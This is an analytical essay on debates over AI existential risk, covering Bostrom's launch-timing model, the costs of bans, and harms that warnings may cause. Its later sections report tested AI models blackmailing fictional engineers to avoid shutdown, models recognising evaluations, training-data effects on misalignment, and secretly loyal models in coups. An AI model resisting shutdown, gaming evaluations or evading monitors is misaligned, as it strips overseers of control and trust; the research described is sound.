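Häggström first objects to the person-affecting view itself, which gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. He cares about those generations, and Bostrom's paper does not account for that preference. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others, but argues that it roughly cancels out, since the young want their grandparents to live and the old want their grandchildren to be safe.

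A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people. He said they spend much less on climate change and nuclear waste than on comforts for the living, and leave their successors with large debts. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

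Others in the discussion doubted that the public cares so much about humanity's distant future. One cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not see extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This is decent evidence that most people do not make decisions with the far future in mind, but it does not show that they would accept a 20 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives.

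One argument against the paper starts from a footnote, where Bostrom says that the chance of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. So in the simplest model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with very long lives for the rest. A commenter pointed out that nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the survivors of the second could have descendants. Bostrom replied that his model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what level of risk is acceptable. He also thought that letting technology advance might differ morally from killing people by lottery.

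The surgery comparison also raises the problem of consent. The patient presumably agrees to the operation, but a company could launch superintelligence without asking anyone. Häggström thinks that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He calls Bostrom's silence on this shockingly elitist. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that a doctor can analyse the odds and leave the decision to the patient, and that his own analysis is likewise separate from the question of who should decide. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand for majority agreement. A majority would be hard to win at present, at least in the United States, where most people already think AI is developing too fast.

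The patients would also disagree among themselves about timing. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor gain most from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours speed. He rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would favour delay because the young would have the most to lose. He argues that people tire of life at that age largely because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

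Medicine could also improve without superintelligence, which would weaken the case for haste. Bostrom imagines learning that treatments will cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people could expect to live to see it. No more people would die during those 50 years of safety research than now die in less than ten years. Anyone who finds the surgery comparison convincing therefore has a strong reason to fund research on ageing, which would help people even if superintelligence never came.

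Häggström's last complaint is that the paper has a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom say he was only exploring one view while readers remember the slogan about harbours and feel entitled to race. A LessWrong commenter made the same prediction about readers. Bostrom admitted this was plausible and said he had no special talent for staying on message. He defended the paper as one part of a larger moral view in which several theories each get some weight, like parties in a parliament. He also writes in the paper that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. It is fair to hold him to that, along with anyone who quotes the 97 per cent figure as a tolerable risk.

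### The contrast with "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about delay when he took an impersonal view. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) concerns the enormous number of good lives that a technologically advanced civilisation could support, some of which are lost with each year of delay. But in the 2026 paper, Bostrom summarises it as concluding that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

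Reducing existential risk can matter far more than avoiding delay because a good future could last so long. If it lasted a billion years, each equally good, a delay of a thousand years would waste one millionth of its total value. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would gain 1 per cent of the total, equal to ten million years. Häggström quotes a stronger claim Bostrom made in 2013, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström had written that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took that claim literally, and he now says the same, more forcefully, about the timing paper.

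The impersonal view does not favour waiting forever, however, because other dangers build up. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those dangers against the risk of launching. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk that other dangers would add during that year.

Suppose again that AI's risk starts at 50 per cent and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year, this rule gives a wait of about 38 years, until AI's risk has fallen to just under 1 per cent. If other dangers are ten times as great, the wait is about 17 years and the remaining risk is about 9 per cent. Bostrom's person-affecting model gave a wait of 9.4 years and a risk of 19 per cent. These figures are only illustrative,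 but they show how much the choice of moral view can matter even when everyone agrees about the danger.

Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also noticed that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk, since a developer with a somewhat safer system may launch it sooner.

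Bostrom's two arguments against halting AI rest on different values. Someone who cares about all future people should hardly mind a 30-year delay but should dread a permanent ban. Someone who cares only about people alive today should mind every year of delay, but should care little whether a ban lasts a century or forever.

### A ban can end, but extinction cannot

People who favour a halt can reply to the overshoot argument that a later government can lift a mistaken ban, but nobody can reverse human extinction. It therefore seems wiser to risk a mistaken ban than to risk extinction.

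That works only if people lift the ban before something else destroys civilisation. If the yearly chance of lifting it is h and the yearly chance of another existential catastrophe is k, the chance that the ban ends in time is h/(h + k). When h is 2 per cent and k is 0.1 per cent, this is about 95 per cent. If stigma and strict enforcement reduce h to 0.1 per cent, it falls to 50 per cent.

On the impersonal view, then, the reply is strong as long as the ban remains fairly easy to lift. It also changes how to use the break-even example, which counted only a permanent failure to build AI as a loss. If one in four bans were permanent, concern could raise the chance of a ban by almost ten percentage points before it cancelled a two-point gain in safety, ignoring any losses from delay.

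The reply is much weaker on a person-affecting view, because many people would die during the ban. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 71 per cent of the people alive at the start of a 50-year ban would be dead by the end of it, so they would not benefit when a future government lifted it.

A halt may also leave the world in a worse position when it ends. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving while large AI projects were paused, developers could make a sudden leap once they resumed, before anyone had time to get used to weaker systems. A ban that is easy to lift could also end too soon, perhaps at the next election, before safety research has achieved much. The best arrangement would set out in advance what evidence would end the ban and fund the research to produce it, but sufficiently precise criteria would be hard to write.

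### The precedent of nuclear power

Nuclear power is the obvious historical test, since it is a useful technology that many people came to fear. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 9 per cent in the early 2020s. If fear caused the decline, too much concern has already held back a useful technology that is much less frightening than superintelligence.

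Fear clearly caused some of the decline in nuclear power. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf but never opened it, because a little over half of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Parliament then banned nuclear power. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Germany sped up its withdrawal after Fukushima and closed its last three reactors in 2023. These reactors could have run for many more years, so cost alone cannot explain the closures.

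In the United States, by contrast, the slump in reactor orders began well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors a year in the early 1970s but only a handful a year from 1975. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, construction costs were rising fast, and high interest rates made every delay more expensive. Fear made the slump worse, and the accident brought new safety rules and further delays for plants under construction.

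No one can say exactly how much of the American decline came from fear and how much from cost and regulation, because each affected the others. Frightened voters wanted stricter rules, which lengthened construction and so raised interest costs. Some of the rules also made reactors safer, so not all of their cost can be blamed on irrational fear. But high costs have persisted even where governments wanted new reactors. The two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. France, which built more than 50 reactors under a programme it expanded in 1974, had similar delays and cost overruns with its newest one, at Flamanville.

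Austria's ban on nuclear power has lasted for nearly half a century, which gives some support to Bostrom's worry about permanence. Other restrictions were easier to undo. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, but parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010, and the country never closed its whole fleet. Fear also never led to a worldwide ban, and China built dozens of reactors while Italy and Germany gave up theirs.

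A permanent ban on superintelligence would need almost every capable country to comply, and the temptation to break it would be greater than with a ban on nuclear power. Italy could give up nuclear power and import electricity from France, but a government that gave up superintelligence while a rival built it might fear for its independence. That makes a permanent ban less likely than the history of nuclear power alone would suggest, unless an AI disaster frightened the great powers' governments as much as their voters. Long delays in particular countries are easier to imagine, especially for uses of AI in medicine or energy, where rules written after an accident could stay in force long after engineers had fixed its cause.

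## What other harm can warnings do?

Besides making a permanent ban more likely, warnings might do harm whatever level of concern about AI is ideal. Critics say warnings recruit people to build AI, turn developers against safety researchers, use up credibility, drive people to despair or violence, and teach AI systems to misbehave. A careful writer can avoid harm that comes from how a warning is written, but harm that any honest warning would do is a reason not to publish one at all.

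### Drawing people into building AI

Anyone who warns about superintelligence also tells the audience that it would be enormously powerful. That power attracts some listeners. Others accept the danger and decide they had better build the technology before somebody less careful does.

The founding of OpenAI is the clearest example. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In May he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI that December. The email later came out in a lawsuit between them.

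*Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, links to a 2023 post in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, a critic, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work). Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, but other facts support the claim. DeepMind's founders approached Peter Thiel, an early investor, around the time of a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, had become worried about AI by reading Yudkowsky.

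Other examples in the discussion are weaker. One contributor says that Scott Alexander's blog significantly influenced several leading AI companies, and points to "Meditations on Moloch", his 2014 essay on how competition pushes people into results none of them wants. But people can admire an essay against races without it having led them to join one. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a more plausible case. He warned that companies did not know how to control superintelligence, but also argued that the United States had to build it before China did, which readers could easily take as a call to hurry.

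It is harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies began hiring the field's leading researchers. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book came out. Somebody would probably have built large language models anyway, perhaps a few years later and with less interest in alignment. The founders' statements are therefore good evidence that the warnings influenced who built AI, and some evidence that the warnings sped it up, but the statements don't show that the world is worse off as a result.

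Serazio (2026) makes another version of the complaint in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, arguing that talk of extinction helps sell AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for stock-market listings worth around a trillion dollars, and investors will pay that much only for an extremely powerful technology. Serazio reasons that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely do routine office work. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, but Serazio replies that a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement.

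Fear of extinction may help sell AI, but Serazio offers little evidence that it does. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If fear of extinction attracted customers, some companies would probably use it in their advertisements. Investors may respond differently, but he gives no figures on them. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, but that is very different from wanting to buy it. Companies that call their product deadly also invite regulation.

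By 2026 the industry had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars, so another essay on the dangers of superintelligence will draw in few builders who would not have come anyway. Researchers can reduce the remaining effect by explaining why even a well-meaning company would struggle to control superintelligence, which weakens the idea that the right people should build it first. But they can't warn about the danger without saying that superintelligence would be powerful, so most of this harm comes with any warning.

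### Turning developers against their critics

Bostrom told Fitch that, ideally, AI developers and the people who work on AI safety would become one community. He feared that developers would unite defensively if they were accused, which matters because developers must put most safety measures into practice.

Something similar happened in nanotechnology. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler predicted machines that would build objects atom by atom. He was an enthusiast, but he also described an accident in which self-copying machines would consume everything alive, and mentioned its name, "grey goo". The idea reached a much wider audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up some research in nanotechnology, genetics and robotics.

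The United States was starting a large nanotechnology programme at the time, mostly for research on new materials, and its supporters did not want the public to associate it with the end of the world. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and one of the programme's most prominent champions, argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. He ended a published exchange with Drexler in 2003 by accusing him and the people around him of having "scared our children". Congress passed a law that year authorising billions of dollars for nanotechnology, but for anything resembling Drexler's idea, the law offered only a study of whether molecules could assemble themselves into useful devices. Drexler later said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

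Fear was only one cause of the split. Many chemists thought Smalley was right about the science, and they might have rejected Drexler's machines even if nobody had found them frightening. But Smalley's remark about children shows that he objected to the alarm as well. The case suggests that polite wording may not prevent hostility. Drexler did not portray chemists as villains, and he wanted the technology to succeed, yet his vivid description of an accident came to threaten other people's funding.

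In 2025, political attacks on AI "doomers" began to resemble the nanotechnology dispute. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In October David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into passing rules that would hold back its smaller rivals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on AI safety. Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax in 2026.

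Dario Amodei puts some of the blame on the people who gave the warnings. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* quotes the advice in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both treating doom as inevitable and thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He argued that sensational voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, and that a backlash was bound to follow. He has an interest in saying so, since he runs an AI company and others have called him a doomer too. Money explains much of the backlash regardless of tone, because an investor with billions of dollars in AI will oppose strict regulation however politely researchers ask for it.

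Developers have also not united against their critics in the way Bostrom feared, as the employees' joint letter in July 2026 and their chief executives' support for a slowdown in September showed. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group on the opposite side from Brockman's fund. Nanotechnology developers could deny that the dangerous machines were possible, but AI developers cannot easily say this about superintelligence because they have told investors that they intend to build it. Most of the hostility in 2026 came from politicians and investors, who can block laws but do not decide how engineers test models.

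This harm depends more than the last on how people warn. An engineer has reason to feel accused by a researcher who calls engineers murderers, but not by one who writes that companies are racing because each would fall behind if it stopped. Still, any warning that asks people to give up something valuable will make some enemies.

### Predictions that do not come true

People may stop listening to someone who keeps predicting disasters that never arrive. The best measurements of this come from weather forecasting. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that American tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, apparently because residents had learned to ignore the warnings. But a later survey in the south-eastern United States found little sign that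 false alarms made people less likely to take shelter, so even here the evidence is mixed.

Nobody seems to have measured the same effect for AI. Oklahoma residents hear several tornado warnings a year and can find out within an hour whether each one was right. Warnings that superintelligence could cause human extinction concern a single event that may be years away, and being right would not restore the forecaster's reputation, because no one would survive.

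A date makes a warning easier to check. In the post that Serazio quotes, Coxon wrote that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In the trailer for a 2026 documentary, a speaker mentions knowing AI-risk researchers who do not expect their children to reach high school. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues put a year in the title of their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. They said at the time that superintelligence could easily take longer, but many people will remember only the title.

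When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, how much credibility the forecaster should lose depends on the probability he gave. Suppose a listener is 50 per cent confident in a forecaster's estimate of the risk by 2030, and thinks the only alternative is that there is no danger. If the forecaster gave a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe and 2030 passes safely, the listener's confidence should fall to about 9 per cent. If he gave a 10 per cent chance, it should fall only to about 47 per cent. In practice, people who heard "AI could kill us all by 2030" may forget that "could" included a small chance, and they may treat both forecasters as wrong.

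Audiences may also discredit a warning because disaster has not come, even if the warning never set a date. Serazio opens his article with the alarm over a new model and the call for a moratorium in the open letter of March 2023, then reveals that this was three and a half years ago. The letter called on companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They did not pause, and civilisation has survived. But the letter never said that disaster would follow within a few years, so the years since have not refuted it.

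People can also easily mistake an averted danger for a failed forecast. In the 1970s chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer has begun to recover. Scientists know the treaty worked because they can measure the gases declining in the atmosphere. By contrast, Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Fewer did, largely because farmers in Asia adopted better varieties of wheat and rice. Better farming averted part of the danger, but his forecast was still wrong, because he had said it was too late to prevent the famines.

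Warnings about the millennium bug were partly justified. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle the year 2000, and very little went wrong. Engineers had fixed many real faults, but countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so some of the predictions were probably exaggerated.

The best way to tell whether a warning averted harm or was a false alarm is to compare places that acted on it with places that did not. This works badly for existential risk because everyone shares one outcome. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody could observe what would have happened if the company had released it. Researchers can protect their credibility by publishing their probabilities and stating in advance what would change their minds. They can also say which measures would reduce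 the danger, so that if those measures succeed, critics cannot treat the absence of disaster as proof that the warning was wrong. Credibility therefore depends mainly on how people warn, although even a well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster will usually look wrong afterwards.

### Distress and violence

A warning that succeeds will upset some people, because it tells them that they and their children might die. There seems to be no good study of how much distress AI warnings cause, but research on climate change gives some idea of what is possible. In 2021, Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59 per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 per cent said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. But these young people had also lived through heatwaves and floods, so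 the survey could not show how much of their distress came from warnings.

Telling people the truth about a danger unavoidably causes some distress, as when a doctor gives a patient a bad diagnosis. Exaggerating the danger, or describing it without mentioning anything people can do about it, adds distress without any benefit.

Violence is a graver possibility. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home at about four in the morning on 10 April, setting an outside gate on fire. The authorities say he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

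The accused had written about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to court documents cited in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Local News Matters (2026) reports that officers found a document called "Your Last Warning". Federal authorities say the document advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses.

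No court has established any of this. Prosecutors in San Francisco charged the man with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and federal prosecutors added explosives and firearms charges. El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026) reports that his public defender called the case a property crime at best and said the man was autistic and had been having a mental health crisis. He pleaded not guilty in May, according to ABC Color's *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026). On 8 July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that hearing, prosecutors have to show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

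Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who think the end is near will take greater risks and accept more extreme acts, because ordinary moral rules seem to matter less. She points to the Islamic State, which used an apocalyptic vision to mobilise its followers, and to white supremacists who attack infrastructure to speed up society's collapse. She adds that the man accused in San Francisco told podcast reporters before the attack that AI would probably end the human race.

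Belief in an approaching catastrophe is a very weak predictor of violence, even though someone who believed that a few named people were about to kill everyone might see killing them as self-defence. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said that they were living in the end times, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Tens of millions of Americans likewise tell pollsters that AI may well wipe out humanity. When a rare believer does become dangerous, something else must contribute, such as isolation or mental illness.

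Her other examples don't fit the argument well either. Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with home-made bombs, hated industrial society as a whole, and his campaign ended in the 1990s, long before most people had heard of AI risk. Abrams also discusses the Zizians, a cult-like group whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. She links the group to six deaths, but the dead included a landlord and a border guard, and none of them was an AI executive.

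Warnings could still make violence slightly more likely. In an audience of hundreds of millions, even a tiny effect on each person could produce another attack. An attack would be terrible for the victims and could discredit everyone who campaigns peacefully for slower development. Topky's *Útok na šéfa OpenAI* reports that after the fire, Altman called fear and anxiety about AI justified but asked people to soften their rhetoric and tactics.

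Abrams likewise wants companies to be open about the risks but stick to facts and avoid "doomerism". Her advice would be clearer if she separated a frightening conclusion from a call for desperate measures. A researcher can say that extinction is likely and also explain why violence would not prevent it. Killing one chief executive would leave the company and its rivals in place and make governments less willing to listen. The worst risk comes from treating named people as murderers and claiming that no lawful remedy can work. Researchers can avoid both without playing down the danger.

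### Teaching AI to misbehave

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including science fiction and research on treacherous AI. A model trained on many stories in which an AI deceives its makers might learn that AIs behave this way, then do the same. Writing as TurnTrout (2025), Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in the essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He asked AI companies to test for the effect and act quickly if they found it.

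Some signs of this had already appeared. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, although they had shown it no examples of Pangolin doing so. Anthropic also found that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's published research. But Turner told Transformer that the danger was still "pretty hypothetical".

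Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one version's artificial documents and well in the other's.

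They then asked the models 4,174 questions about what an AI should do in some situation, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. One question was whether an AI designing its successor should pass on its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503, which tested whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

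| What the model read | Misaligned answers, situations the documents covered | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI clearly affects its answers. But the extra documents about bad behaviour raised misalignment by only six percentage points, and only in situations the documents covered. The filter had a bigger effect, a 14-point improvement, but it removed science fiction and general discussion of AI along with researchers' warnings, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the warnings.

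Companies train a model further to be helpful and harmless before releasing it, so Tice and colleagues did the same with all four versions. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still gave misaligned answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained with the good examples. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour was less misaligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training. But when they added such documents only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the increase in misalignment lasted.

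These models are far smaller than the ones companies sell, and they had to choose between two written answers instead of acting over many steps. The researchers could not afford to repeat each training run, and they left out some of the methods that leading companies use after pretraining. The effect might be larger or smaller in a frontier model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's worry that the effect could get much worse once models start to see themselves as superhuman, because nearly everything people have written about superhuman AI is bleak.

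Anthropic's experience suggests that the effect matters in large models but that companies can correct it. In one test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed fictional engineers up to 96 per cent of the time to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training an experimental model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. With these and other changes, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. Anthropic admits that its methods cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in other circumstances.

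The company's experiments show that the behaviour came mainly from pretraining, but they don't show that stories about evil AI caused it. A commenter on TurnTrout's essay gives a reason for doubt. When researchers traced which training texts had most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to keep running, the top result was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The second was a story about a man dying of thirst who meets a snake. People write constantly about self-preservation, so a model can learn it from stories that have nothing to do with AI.

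Kokotajlo worried that readers would use Turner's argument against anyone who talked about misaligned AI, and asked him for a disclaimer. Turner added one, saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions and that the intervention should happen in AI training. He also doubted that self-censorship would be large enough to make a difference. A rough calculation supports him. A 5,000-word essay is about 7,000 tokens, or one part in 80 million of the training data for Tice and colleagues' models, and frontier models are trained on far more.

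Another commenter, Martin Randall, argued that the warnings could have been a mistake only if ordinary text were safe to train on and text about misaligned AI were the only source of danger. Even then, he wrote, the mistake had already been made once films like *2001* existed, and from that point people needed to discuss the danger to avoid it. He overlooks that more such text might make the problem worse. But a company that wants to prevent this can easily add good examples. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them during the last 1 per cent of pretraining, and their models' average scores on tests of general ability fell by only two to four percentage points.

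Publishing how researchers catch misbehaving models may be riskier than publishing warnings. Transformer reports that Claude Sonnet 4 recognised it was being tested less than 10 per cent of the time in some evaluations, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it more than 80 per cent of the time, probably because its training had included similar tests. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, wants companies to filter discussions of security measures out of training data, so that a misaligned model would have to work out how to get round them and might make a mistake that people notice. Researchers can keep such details away from the web crawlers that collect training text without toning down their public warnings.

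### Which harms have the best evidence

The strongest evidence is that warnings helped draw people into building AI, because founders and investors have said so. The effect on trained models comes second. It is the only one of the five harms tested in a controlled experiment, which found that extra text about bad behaviour did little harm, and none in situations the text had not covered. Hostility between developers and critics ranks third, since nanotechnology offers a real precedent, but scientific disagreement and money explain much of the hostility. The evidence for lost credibility comes mostly from tornado warnings. The claim that warnings cause violence has the weakest support, which consists of an untried criminal case and comparisons with very different movements.

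The order would be different if it ranked these harms by how much a researcher should worry about them when writing the next warning. AI's founders have already been recruited, and one more essay will hardly affect a model. But a failed prediction or a cruel attack on a named engineer could still do damage, and the researcher can prevent both.

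## What would work on the beneficial side consist of, and is it neglected?

People who recommend working on AI's benefits may mean any of three activities. The first is speeding up useful applications, such as new medicines. The second is describing good futures in enough detail for others to aim at them. The third is steering institutions and AI systems now, so that a civilisation that survives superintelligence also does well afterwards. Companies already spend heavily on applications, while some kinds of steering have hardly any funders, so whether beneficial work is neglected may depend on the activity.

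### Applications, visions and steering

James Collins's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses AI to look for new antibiotics. His team trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules whose effect on the bacterium *E. coli* they had measured, then used it to rank about 6,000 compounds already studied for other purposes. In 2020 they reported that one of the top candidates, an abandoned diabetes drug they named halicin, killed many bacteria that resist existing antibiotics and cleared infections in mice. A promising molecule still needs years of trials, but a new antibiotic would help people whatever happens with superintelligence.

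Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* attempts to describe a good future in detail. He distinguishes a world where nobody needs to work for a living from one where even leisure activities lose their practical purpose. For example, someone who exercises to stay healthy has no reason to go to the gym if a pill does the same. Bostrom argues that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, goals they set themselves as in a game, and ties to traditions and to one another. The book helps readers judge whether such a future is worth having, but it doesn't explain how a government could bring it about.

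The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, tries to supply some of the missing steps through its Existential Hope programme, which publishes interviews and teaches people to write scenarios of good futures. The programme's *AI Pathways* project (2025) describes two versions of 2035. In one, people build powerful AI tools for science and medicine but hold back from building highly autonomous agents. In the other, they spread AI widely and favour technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Nobody seems to have measured whether such scenarios change what companies or governments do.

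*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is an example of steering. Seizing a country by force has always required soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could replace these people, and that someone inside an AI company could make its models secretly loyal to himself. They recommend that companies and governments agree on rules against using AI for a coup, audit models for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving a few people sole access to the most powerful systems. These safeguards would matter even if every model did exactly what its operators wanted.

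### Surviving times Flourishing

The most careful argument for more beneficial work is mainly about steering. William MacAskill and Philip Trammell, an economist, set it out in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They take the impersonal view and assume that nearly all the value at stake lies in the distant future. Surviving, or S, is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 to lock civilisation into a future worth almost nothing. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if civilisation survives in this sense, as a fraction of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then roughly

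V = S × F

Both extinction and a takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value count as failures to survive. A "best feasible" future is at the 99.99th percentile of the futures that might happen, and "almost nothing" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero on the same scale. MacAskill and Trammell also assume that nobody today can change the chance of surviving after 2100. That chance then multiplies the value of every option equally, so they can leave it out.

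MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, gives an example with numbers close to his own views. Suppose civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and its future, if it survives, will be worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting the future while leaving the risk unchanged would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of the future if civilisation survives from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the risk, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10 per cent.

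In general, perfecting the future gains S(1 − F), and removing the risk gains F(1 − S). The starting values in the table come from MacAskill and Trammell, except for the pair in the first row, which suits someone about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

| Chance of surviving | Value of the future if civilisation survives | Gain from removing all risk (points) | Gain from perfecting the future (points) | Ratio |
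|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |

Perfecting the future would gain more than eliminating the risk of catastrophe whenever the chance of survival (S) is greater than Flourishing (F). In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essays, Seth Herd objected that MacAskill's case required a risk of catastrophe below 10 per cent, which Herd considered far too optimistic. MacAskill replied that if Flourishing is 10 per cent, the risk only has to be below 90 per cent, although the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises.

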